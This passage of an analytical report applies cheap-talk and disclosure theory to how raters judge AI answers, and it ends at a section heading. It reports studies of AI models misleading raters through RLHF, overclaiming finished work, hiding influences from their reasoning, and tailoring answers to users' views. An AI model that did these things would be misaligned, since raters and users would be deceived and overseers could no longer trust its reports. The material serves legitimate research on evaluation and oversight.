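# Hard evidence and cheap talk in AI-generated justifications

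## What a justification contains and what a rater can check

AI systems that answer questions in writing usually add reasons to believe the answer, which together form its justification. A reply may quote a source, cite a book, work through a calculation, report that a program passed its tests, or assure the reader that it is all correct. A reader can check some of these reasons with a little work, but others describe events the reader did not see.

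Economists have studied the two situations separately since the early 1980s. Theories of cheap talk deal with statements that a speaker can make freely and the listener cannot verify. Theories of disclosure deal with evidence that a speaker can withhold but cannot forge. The two kinds of theory predict very different behaviour. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) argue in *Verification Required* that neither theory alone fits settings such as insurance claims or hiring, where people combine verifiable facts with an unverifiable story. AI answers usually combine them too, and people's judgments of those answers help shape later ones.

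### How ratings train a model

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a large body of writing, and developers later tune it on people's judgements. They show a person, the rater, a question with one or more answers, and ask which answer is better or whether an answer is acceptable. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers use these preferences as a proxy for what they want, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

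Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training uses only the reward model's score. Experts without a time limit could establish correctness, but consulting them at the scale of training would cost too much.

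Raters work under time limits. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a program. A rater of Google's AI answers had her time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, according to a newspaper investigation reprinted in the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Google replied, as Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reported, that such ratings help to measure its systems and do not directly affect its models. But a company that compares two versions of a model by their ratings and releases the better-rated one also selects for approval, though more slowly. Lambert describes a newer kind of training in which the reward comes from tasks with verifiable results. This training needs no rater where a program can check the result, but the check may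 not cover the assurances written around it.

In economic models of communication, the sender holds information and the receiver acts on the sender's message. Here the rater is the receiver, and the AI model can be treated as the sender for two reasons. First, an AI agent (a model that can open files and run commands) leaves a log of what it did, and a rater who sees only the final text lacks that information. Second, training pushes the model's answers towards whatever wins approval, and "wanting approval" need not mean more than that.

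Suppose some of a model's answers end with "I checked this carefully", and raters approve those answers slightly more often. Training on those ratings will make the sentence more frequent. This can happen even if the model has no belief about whether it checked anything and no plan to deceive.

Wen and colleagues found support for this in their experiments. They used ordinary training methods and did not set out to reward deception. Across three set-ups, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In one set-up, raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages describe past systems, but the mechanism requires only a gap between what raters approve and what is correct. In this report, "fabrication" therefore means producing something that looks like evidence but has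 no basis, whatever the cause.

### One answer, line by line

A company with 2,000 employees wants to know what share of them would favour a four-day week. A manager asks an AI system for the smallest random sample that will give the share to within 3 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, and for a short program that computes it. Here is an invented answer, with an invented handbook in it:

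> You need to survey 1,068 people. Hale and Moreno advise, "When the true proportion is unknown, use one half, which gives the largest sample" (*Practical Survey Sampling*, 2011, p. 84). The calculation is 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² = 1,067.1, rounded up to 1,068. The attached program does this calculation for any margin of error. All tests pass. I am 90% sure of this result. I checked this carefully.

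To verify the quotation, the rater has to find the words in the handbook and read the surrounding text. That takes seconds if the right page is already on the screen, but it could take an afternoon if the handbook is in a library across town. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, timed people who judged whether cited text supported a claim. They needed 31 seconds per claim when the citation led to a whole passage, 14 seconds when it led to an exact stretch of text, and 9 seconds when that stretch was shorter and tied to the single claim. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, found that just paraphrasing quotations made verification take over 40% longer. A rater who finds the sentence on page 84 still does not know whether it supports the answer, because it might come from a chapter about national opinion polls, where the population is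 practically unlimited.

Whether the book exists is a separate question. To check the references in its collection of real and invented ones, *CiteAudit* (2026) prescribes searching scholarly databases, publishers' sites and repositories, then comparing title, authors, venue and year. This probably takes minutes by hand. The search stage of *CiteCheck* (2026), a tool for detecting invented references, takes an average of 8.7 seconds per reference, not counting the time needed to judge whether the records found match. A match shows that the book exists, but an empty search is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the book may be obscure or badly catalogued. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia, whose staff receive requests for documents that AI systems have made up, said that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist", Futurism reported.

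A rater might ignore the handbook and look up the statement itself. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 1,913 claims from AI answers against web pages collected in advance, with up to ten pages per claim. For 29% of the claims, the pages neither confirmed nor refuted the claim. The time per check will vary a good deal, but three minutes is a workable assumption for rough estimates.

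The calculation is right and takes less than a minute with a pocket calculator, but the formula is wrong for this company. It assumes that the sample is a negligible fraction of the population. With an uncorrected sample size n₀ and a population of N people, the standard correction is n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N), which here gives 1,067.1 / (1 + 1,066.1/2,000), or about 696.1. A sample of 697 employees would therefore be enough, which is more than a third lower than the headline answer. A rater who knows survey statistics would see the error almost at once, but someone without that training could recheck the arithmetic repeatedly without finding it.

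"All tests pass" contains four claims: that tests exist, that they ran, that they ran on the attached version, and that none failed. A rater who can code and has the program and its tests might rerun the tests in a minute or two, but would need longer to read them. Reading them is necessary because a test can repeat the program's mistake and still pass, as a test that expects 1,068 would in the example.

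*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs for engineering simulations written by AI agents. One program passed the agent's own tests and then failed all six of the evaluator's checks. In 137 of the 249, the agent had tried only a narrow set of inputs and used checks too general to verify the numbers. Another recurring fault was that the agent changed the program after the last test. Even full records do not always show what went wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied 395 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then withdrawn or corrected, and for 56 of them the exact fault could not be established from the work records. Dealing with a challenged claim took 4.3 further messages from the user on average and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded working time.

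The rater cannot verify the stated confidence by checking this one answer, because "90% sure" is compatible with both a right answer and a wrong one. The rater would have to collect many answers with the same figure and count how many are correct. Checking a hundred of them, at the assumed three minutes each, would take five hours, and the resulting percentage would typically still be off by about three points through chance alone. The rater would then know how far to trust the model's "90%" on questions of that kind, but not whether 1,068 is right. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, accordingly class confidence wording as a way of presenting knowledge, which does not establish correctness.

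The statement "I checked this carefully" names neither the thing checked nor the method. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running tests, trying the program on a concrete input or inspecting the finished file as verification, but not a bare statement such as "looks correct". A rater needs the log to find out which of these happened. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave nine raters only the text that AI models had produced after being instructed to follow a certain procedure. The raters recognised none of the fifteen sessions in which the model had followed it. Shin explains this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no reader can extract more information about the procedure from a text than the text contains. The theorem doesn't specify how much information the text contains. The evidence that it contains very little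 comes from the raters' results, and this evidence is weak because it rests on fifteen sessions with models that are no longer current.

A rater who has the agent's log can check more. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final reports on file reviews with records of which files they had opened, which requires no guess about intent. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. But the log shows only that text from a file reached the model, so a rater can't use it to check whether the agent read the file "carefully".

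### Six terms

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. For a rater, it is a costless claim that the rater cannot check and that the model could make equally well if it were false. "I checked this carefully", without a log, is a clear example. Calling a claim cheap talk does not mean that it is false or worthless. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that such talk is never credible and the view that it generally works.

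A claim is checkable if somebody could verify it with some effort, whether or not anybody does. The reference to the handbook is checkable because a rater could look it up in a catalogue. Wording that only hints at a source is not checkable, and it is common. Among 368,644 answers in real conversations, Biswas and Lin found language invoking research, experts or some other authority in 31.9%, and a written-out web address in 1.33%.

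Verifying a claim can take time, money or skill. Niwa and colleagues estimated that they spent about $7.50 per claim. Raters may skip this work if they have an easier way to reach a verdict. Annotators for *HAGRID* (2023), a set of AI answers with quoted sources, took three to five times longer to judge whether the quotations supported an answer than to judge whether the answer was informative.

The check rate is the probability that a rater verifies a given checkable claim. If one check takes the assumed three minutes, a rater who has 15 minutes per answer and spends all of them on checking can verify at most about five claims. The answers that Niwa and colleagues collected contained 11.3 claims on average, so even this rater's check rate would be below one half.

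An item is hard evidence if the sender can produce it only when what it shows is true, or if the rater would certainly find out if it were false. The multiplication in the example is hard evidence for a rater who always redoes it. It proves only that the multiplication is right, and the manager wanted to know more than that.

Commitment, finally, is the assumption that the sender's rule for what to say in each case is fixed in advance and that the receiver knows the rule. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a comparison of game theory with machine learning, distinguishes the theory of persuasion from that of cheap talk by the sender's advance commitment to an information policy. An AI model only partly meets this assumption. Its parameters fix the rule between rounds of training, but raters do not know the rule, and their verdicts are used to change it.

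### Why the same sentence can be hard or soft

Whether a statement is cheap talk, a checkable claim or hard evidence depends on what it claims, the tools at hand, the rater's skill and time, and what happens after a false claim is discovered. For example, "all tests pass" is cheap talk to a rater who sees only the text. If the program is attached, it becomes a checkable claim for a programmer with ten minutes, but little changes for someone who cannot code. If a separate system reruns the tests on every answer and rejects each answer whose report is false, the statement is hard evidence that the tests pass.

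*Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2004) models the kind of communication as depending on both sides' motives and abilities, whereas most earlier work took soft or hard information as given. The economist Kartik's model gives the sender a cost of lying. Varying that cost produces a range of cases between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, so hardness can come in degrees.

*HydroMind* (2026) shows that the software around a language model can affect how well its claims hold up. The same model studied four research questions in hydrology under three software set-ups and submitted 84 claims in all. With general-purpose tools, 30% of its claims failed on recheck. The second set-up added specialised modelling tools and kept the code and settings behind every claim on record, and 20% failed. The third also required the model to write down its standards of acceptance before it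 saw the final results, and 5% failed. The exact percentages are shaky with so few claims. Still, making claims checkable did not by itself give them much better support, since the share with statistical support from the experiment itself was 48% without the records and 53% with them. It rose to 83% when the third set-up added the requirement to write down standards first.

### The running example

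To compare these situations, suppose that one third of a model's answers are correct. The rater knows this but cannot tell by looking which ones they are. Approving a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one cause the rater the same loss, c. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, given everything the rater has seen, then approving it has an expected loss of (1 − p)c and rejecting it has an expected loss of pc. The rater approves when p is at least one half, which includes the tie where both expected losses are equal, and rejects otherwise. The model gains from every approval, whether the answer is right or wrong. The one-third figure is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate of any real system's accuracy.

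In a batch of 300 answers, 100 are correct and 200 are wrong. A rater with nothing else to go on assigns each answer a probability of one third and rejects them all, at the price of losing 100 correct answers. A rater who could see the truth would approve those 100 and make no mistakes. What a justification can do is move p for some of the answers, and the question is how far each kind of support moves it:

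- How many of the 300 answers win approval if the model can attach any sentence to any answer?
- How many win approval if the model can withhold genuine evidence but cannot forge it?
- What changes if the model's rule for what to say is fixed in advance and the rater knows it?
- If the model can forge a piece of evidence, how often must raters check it before its presence lifts p from one third to one half?

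## Claims that cannot be checked

Whether a rater can learn anything from an unverifiable sentence depends on how far the model's interests differ from the rater's. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) presents the standard formal model of this problem. In it, the sender wants the receiver to have a roughly correct but slightly exaggerated idea, which is a milder conflict than the one in the running example.

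### A sender that exaggerates

In the simplest version, the sender sees a number ω (the state), such as the quality of an answer, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender can send any message, and the message itself does not affect either side's loss. The receiver, who has not seen ω, then chooses an action a, such as a grade. The receiver's loss is (a − ω)², so the receiver wants the grade to match the quality. The sender's loss is (a − ω − b)², so the sender wants the grade to exceed the quality by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Both sides know these rules, including b.

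The receiver can't simply believe an exact report. If it did, a sender with a bias of 0.05 that saw 0.50 would report 0.55. A receiver that expected this would subtract 0.05, so the sender would do better to report 0.60, and the receiver would then have to subtract more.

Rough reports escape this spiral. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone) the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides from MIT, derives the intervals from what happens at their boundaries. Take a boundary t, with an interval of length ℓ below it and one of length m above it. A receiver who knows only the interval chooses its midpoint, which is t − ℓ/2 or t + m/2. A sender that sees exactly t must find the two equally good, because otherwise it would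 pay to switch messages for states just beside the boundary. The sender's favourite action at t is t + b, so both midpoints must lie equally far from it:

b + ℓ/2 = m/2 − b, and therefore m = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is thus 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b. This sum must equal 1 and ℓ₁ must be positive, so N distinguishable messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

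With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and the others follow:

| State lies between | Length of interval | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 and 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

The low message is the most precise, because a sender that likes to exaggerate has little reason to send it when it is false. The receiver's average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 without any information. The sender also benefits from this lower error, because its average loss is the receiver's plus b².

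Two messages are possible only if the sender's bias b is below 0.25. At or above that threshold, the sender conveys nothing and the receiver always chooses 0.5. A sender can therefore lose all credibility even though it still prefers higher grades for better answers.

The parties may not reach the informative outcome even when the bias is small. The receiver is right to ignore words that do not depend on the state, and a sender who is ignored has no reason to choose words with care. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, note that this "babbling equilibrium" always exists. The table shows the most that talk can achieve with a bias of 0.05.

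### A sender that wants only approval

The model in the running example gains from every approval. If one sentence won approval and another did not, the model would attach the winning sentence to all 300 answers. Only 100 of those are correct, so p would stay at one third and the rater would reject them.

More elaborate mixtures of sentences don't help the model. The values of p across sentences must average one third, so at least one sentence leaves p at or below one third and leads to rejection. If any other sentence led to approval, the model would use that one instead, so in equilibrium no sentence does, and the rater rejects all 300 answers. The rater is right in 200 cases, the same as without any justification. Some sentences could still accompany correct answers a little more often than others, but never often enough to change a decision.

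This result applies to a rater who knows how strongly each sentence indicates a correct answer. Suppose that 100 of 300 answers are correct, and that early in training "I checked this carefully" appears on 60 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The sentence then raises p to 0.6, and a rater who approves only the answers containing it decides correctly in 220 cases. Training on these approvals spreads the sentence to all 300 answers. A rater who notices this goes back to rejecting everything and is right 200 times. A rater who still trusts the sentence approves everything and is right only 100 times, which is worse than if they had never read it. The rise in approved wrong answers that Wen and colleagues measured would fit a rater who still trusts the sentence.

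### When interests coincide

Now suppose the model still gains when a correct answer is approved, but loses at least slightly when a wrong one is. Approval then benefits the model in exactly the cases where it benefits the rater. As Wolitzky's slides set out, a fully revealing equilibrium exists in this case: the model marks the correct answers, and the rater believes it and approves all 100 without a mistake. The equilibrium exists even though the rater checks none of the claims and making a claim does not itself affect the model's payoff.

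Developers can bring the model's interests closer to the rater's by rewarding correctness where they can establish it. The model must still be able to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. The rater also needs some reason to believe that their interests coincide, because babbling remains an equilibrium even when they do.

Comparisons can be informative even when the sender only wants the receiver to say yes. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good sells, so has no reason to lie about which is better. Under the example's assumptions, an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

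The same reasoning applies to a rater who sees two answers and may approve at most one. If each is correct with probability one third, independently of the other, at least one is correct with probability 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9. A model that can identify correct answers and recommends the better one raises p for that answer above one half, so the rater approves it. This requires the two answers to fail independently, and two attempts at the same question often don't. The result is also fragile, because the model earns the same expected reward for honest and dishonest recommendations. If raters slightly favoured longer answers, for example, training would push the model to recommend the longer one. Wolitzky raises a similar doubt about such equilibria in general.

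Babichenko and colleagues proved that deciding whether the receiver can gain anything from cheap talk in a given situation is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known and probably none exists. When the receiver has only two actions, such as approving and rejecting, they found a fast way to compute the equilibrium that is best for the sender.

### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, used Crawford and Sobel's model to test eight language models. They gave each one the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked it for a message to the receiver. They used biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, for which the theory allows at most 7, 4, 3 and 2 intervals respectively, and a bias of zero as a control.

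By default, the models typically stated the number ω + b, the true state plus their own bias, and did not send intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports lay within 0.002 of that number. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full revelation), the messages averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the bias, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 for the most informative equilibria. These averages exclude one model that often broke the required format. Instructions to maximise payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

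Lack of ability does not fully explain the models' restraint. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four trained to reason at length named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did.

This is limited evidence of honesty. The receiver in the test was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' own messages, so it could subtract the bias, and against such a receiver a plain report leaves the sender with a smaller loss than the equilibrium strategy does. A reader who took the stated number at face value would choose ω + b, which is what the sender wants. The bias was also only a line in the prompt, and the models had not been trained with a reward for messages that served it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results do not show what these models would do when vagueness benefits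 the sender. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts, so its equilibria are a better guide to the direction of the sender's incentives than to the particular message a sender will choose.

### Reports of care

A model can write "I checked this carefully" just as easily when it has checked nothing. How often such assurances are unfounded seems to vary a lot between models. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports unsupported final claims from two language models that had tools available, in 33 of 512 cases for a Qwen model and none of 512 for a Gemma model. A rater who has learned to trust one model's assurances therefore can't assume that another model's are as reliable.

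The Qwen model withdrew or repaired all 33 claims when given evidence against them, and changed none after a reply with no information. This suggests that a rater who asks "are you sure?" without adding anything will learn little. Asking for specifics is more useful. If the model in the survey example had written that it looked up whether the formula assumes a large population, the rater could have checked this and found the error. Reports of having run code are a special case, because running code leaves a record.

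### Stated confidence

One answer is not enough to test a claim like "I am 90% sure", so researchers score many answers together. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

If an answer's true chance of being correct is q, stating p gives an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

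Only the last term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q. A sender therefore gets the lowest expected score by reporting honestly, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. In the running example, a model that states 90% for every answer scores 0.543, while one that always states one third scores 0.222.

That second model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. But it is useless to the rater, who would still reject everything. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise notes that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but gives right and wrong answers identical scores. The rater needs scores that help separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model stated 60% for 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and 20% for the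 other 200, 40 of them correct, it would be just as well calibrated. The rater could then approve the first group, reject the second, and decide correctly in 220 cases.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written themselves and kept private. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the spread shows why a stated confidence means little until somebody has scored the model that produced it.

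A more recent test used much harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and then try to solve them. An audit left 87 problems that were clearly stated and had been open at the start. The model's average stated probability for these was 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by stating 50% every time.

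The order of the model's estimates was more informative than their size. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the highest-rated problems, but without trusting the percentages. However, the model solved only nine problems, some of them by the same method. It also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which it had selected because it thought them solvable, and selecting problems this way favours overestimates. Confidence in a finished answer may be less inflated.

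*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that, on three sets of test questions, models' stated confidence did not fall as the penalty for wrong answers rose, and its calibration hardly changed. Stated confidence therefore does not seem to respond to stakes described in a prompt. But training can raise it without any change in accuracy if raters approve confident answers more often and nobody scores the confidence. Scoring would reveal this, but would counteract it only if the score also counted towards the reward.

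### How the model says it reached the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and many answers also include a short explanation. Researchers call either account faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. A rater who sees only one answer has nothing to compare the account with, but an experimenter can add a known influence and see whether the account mentions it.

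In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint influenced the answer. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of candour. Further training that rewarded models for exploiting hints made them use hints more often, but they disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

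Young repeated the design with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint, and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and another was an answer key obtained without authorisation. Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for the unauthorised answer key to 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation.

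DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in this study, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% overall. No single percentage deserves much weight when the choice of measurement alone changes the result this much. Both studies support the conclusion that models often leave out an influence that demonstrably changed the answer.

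A rater who sees only the final answer is worse off than one who also sees the reasoning. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hints. Some of the gap may instead arise because final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, and because a keyword search is crude, but the rater still misses the information.

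Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that nobody can check an explanation of a model's behaviour directly, because the true causes are usually unknown, but that an experimenter can test the predictions it implies. In one of their cases, a model misstated the range of a function that returns random numbers, and the proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. The model made the error in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names and in one of 30 when the names were changed to "a" and "b". A full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars. It required the original prompt and repeated access to the model, which a rater looking at one finished answer may not have.

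Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model's predictions about itself were no better than the other's predictions about it. If this holds for larger models, a model's explanation of itself is closer to an informed guess than to a first-hand report, though earlier experiments gave conflicting results.

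An explanation can be useful even if it is a guess. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model tested helped other models predict that model's behaviour, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is consistent with the experiments on hints, since an explanation can omit an important influence and still contain a good deal of truth. But the true and invented parts look alike, so a rater has difficulty telling them apart.

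### Judgements and the reader's own views

Suppose the answer about the survey had added that a margin of 3 percentage points is precise enough for the company's decision. A reader could not check that with a calculation or a source alone. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a procedure in which one language model extracts the claims from an answer and another sorts them into correct, incorrect and not verifiable. The last category is for claims that nobody can verify without more context, and many judgements belong in it. Sometimes the missing context is easy to supply. If the company will adopt the four-day week whenever a majority favours it, a 3-point margin is precise enough when the result is 58% but not when it is 51%.

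Where no such standard exists, a rater is likely to think a judgement sound because they would have made it too. Their agreement is poor evidence if the model has adapted the judgement to them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The questions came with signs of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in material that a tool had returned, such as emails or browsing history. Among the answers that sided with the user, the study counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

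In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the signs came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Some of these answers might have taken the same side anyway. To reduce this problem, Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without the signs. A reader whose assistant can search their email may therefore receive a judgement tailored to their politics, with nothing in the reasoning to show it.

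### Claims of absence

Unlike a judgement, the claim that "no study shows otherwise" is a matter of fact. A single contrary study would refute it, but a search that finds none proves as little as it did for the handbook.

A rater's failure to find a contrary study supports the claim that none exists, but how strongly depends on how good the search is. Suppose such claims are true half the time, and the search finds a contrary study in 60% of the cases where one exists. Out of 100 claims, the search refutes 30. Of the 70 that remain, 50 are true, so an empty search raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 71%. If the search finds only one contrary study in five, the probability rises only to about 56%.

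Khaitan and colleagues' list of open problems provides a test of this kind of claim, because calling a problem open means claiming that nobody has published a solution. The model marked three of its 100 problems as solved and described the other 97 as open, but other people had already solved five of those 97. That is about one in twenty, in a field where the model could search the literature, and it is a minimum because it includes only the solutions that came to light. The researchers found them during an almost three-week campaign to solve every problem on the list, and few raters will look that hard.

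A claim that something does not exist is easier to check if the model states where it looked. "I searched these two databases for these terms and found no contrary study" is a much weaker claim than "no study shows otherwise", but a rater can repeat the search.

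## Evidence that cannot be faked but can be withheld

In a disclosure model, where the sender can withhold proof but not forge it, a rater can learn much more than from cheap talk, because missing proof is informative too.

### Unravelling

In a simple example, an answer faces four checks and is equally likely to pass none, one, two, three or all four. The model has access to the number of passes and can either attach a certificate that proves it or say nothing. The rater's grade is the number of passes they expect, and the model's objective is to maximize that grade.

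If the model never attached a certificate, the rater would give every answer the average grade, 2. An answer with four passes would earn more with its certificate, so the model would show it. Answers without a certificate would then have at most three passes, and 1.5 on average, so the model would also show certificates with three passes. The average for the remaining answers would fall to 1, so the model would show those with two passes, and then to 0.5, so it would show even those with one. Only an answer with no passes gains nothing from its certificate, so the rater can grade any answer without one as zero.

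Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) introduced this argument, which economists call unravelling. Their shared result, as stated in Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), is that a sender that can prove any true claim reveals all its evidence in equilibrium.

In the running example, suppose every correct answer comes with a proof and no wrong answer does. The model shows all 100 proofs because each wins an approval. The rater approves those answers, rejects the other 200, and is right all 300 times, compared with 200 under cheap talk.

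This rater didn't need to be suspicious, because an answer without proof starts with a one-third chance of being correct and would be rejected anyway. Suspicion matters when most answers are correct. If 200 of the 300 were correct, a rater who inferred nothing from a missing proof would give every answer without one a two-thirds chance of being correct and approve it. The model would gain nothing by showing proofs, and the rater would approve 100 wrong answers. A rater who rejects answers without proof would get all 200 proofs and make no mistakes.

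The argument assumes that the rater knows what evidence could exist and counts its absence against the model. It also assumes that the model loses nothing by showing evidence and can show everything relevant, with no limit on space or on the rater's patience. Real answers often violate all of these assumptions.

### Silence with an innocent explanation

The rater may not know whether the model has any evidence. According to Jiang's summary, Dye studied this case in 1985, with a sender that sometimes has no evidence and can't prove it has none. Suppose the quality of an answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the model has proof of the exact quality half the time, and the rater gives a grade equal to the quality they expect.

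The model will show its proof only if the quality exceeds some threshold t. Silent answers are then of two kinds. Half of all answers have no proof, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share t/2 of all answers have a proof that the model hides, and their average quality is t/2. The grade for silence is the average over both:

(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t).

At the threshold, the model must be indifferent between showing and hiding, so this grade must equal t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

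The model thus withholds about 41% of the proofs it has. If it withholds the proof for an answer with a proven quality of 0.3, the answer gets a grade of 0.414, because the rater can't distinguish it from an answer that has no proof. Answers that have no proof also get 0.414, which is below their average quality of 0.5. The rater's grade is still correct on average, since about 29% of the answers presented without proof are ones whose low quality the model could have proven.

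Making evidence more common helps less than one might expect, because even a small chance that no proof exists gives a fair number of bad answers an innocent explanation for lacking it. If proof exists with probability r, the same calculation gives a threshold of t = (√(1 − r) − (1 − r))/r. This is 0.24 when proof exists 90% of the time and still 0.09 when it exists 99% of the time.

When the rater approves or rejects answers instead of grading them, correct answers without proof can be rejected. If only half of the 100 correct answers in the running example come with proof, the model shows 50 proofs and the rater approves those answers. The other 250 answers include 50 correct ones, so p is 0.2 and the rater rejects them all. The rater is right about 250 of the 300 answers, which is more than under cheap talk.

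People judging evidence may not know how much of it exists, or whether any exists. Jiang describes a hedge fund that trades privately for a while before it opens to outside investors, who don't know when the private period began. The manager can cut off the start of the trading record and show only the recent returns. Those returns are real, but an investor can't rule out earlier losses, however long the record is.

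A model that chooses how far back to report its test runs is in a similar position. Jiang's analysis gives little reason to treat an admitted failure in such a report as a sign that the report is complete. In equilibrium, the manager sometimes includes early losses that could have been cut, and they don't change the investor's estimate. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, an empty record would look so bad that those with only slightly poor records would do better to show theirs.

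### Costs, and silence that points nowhere

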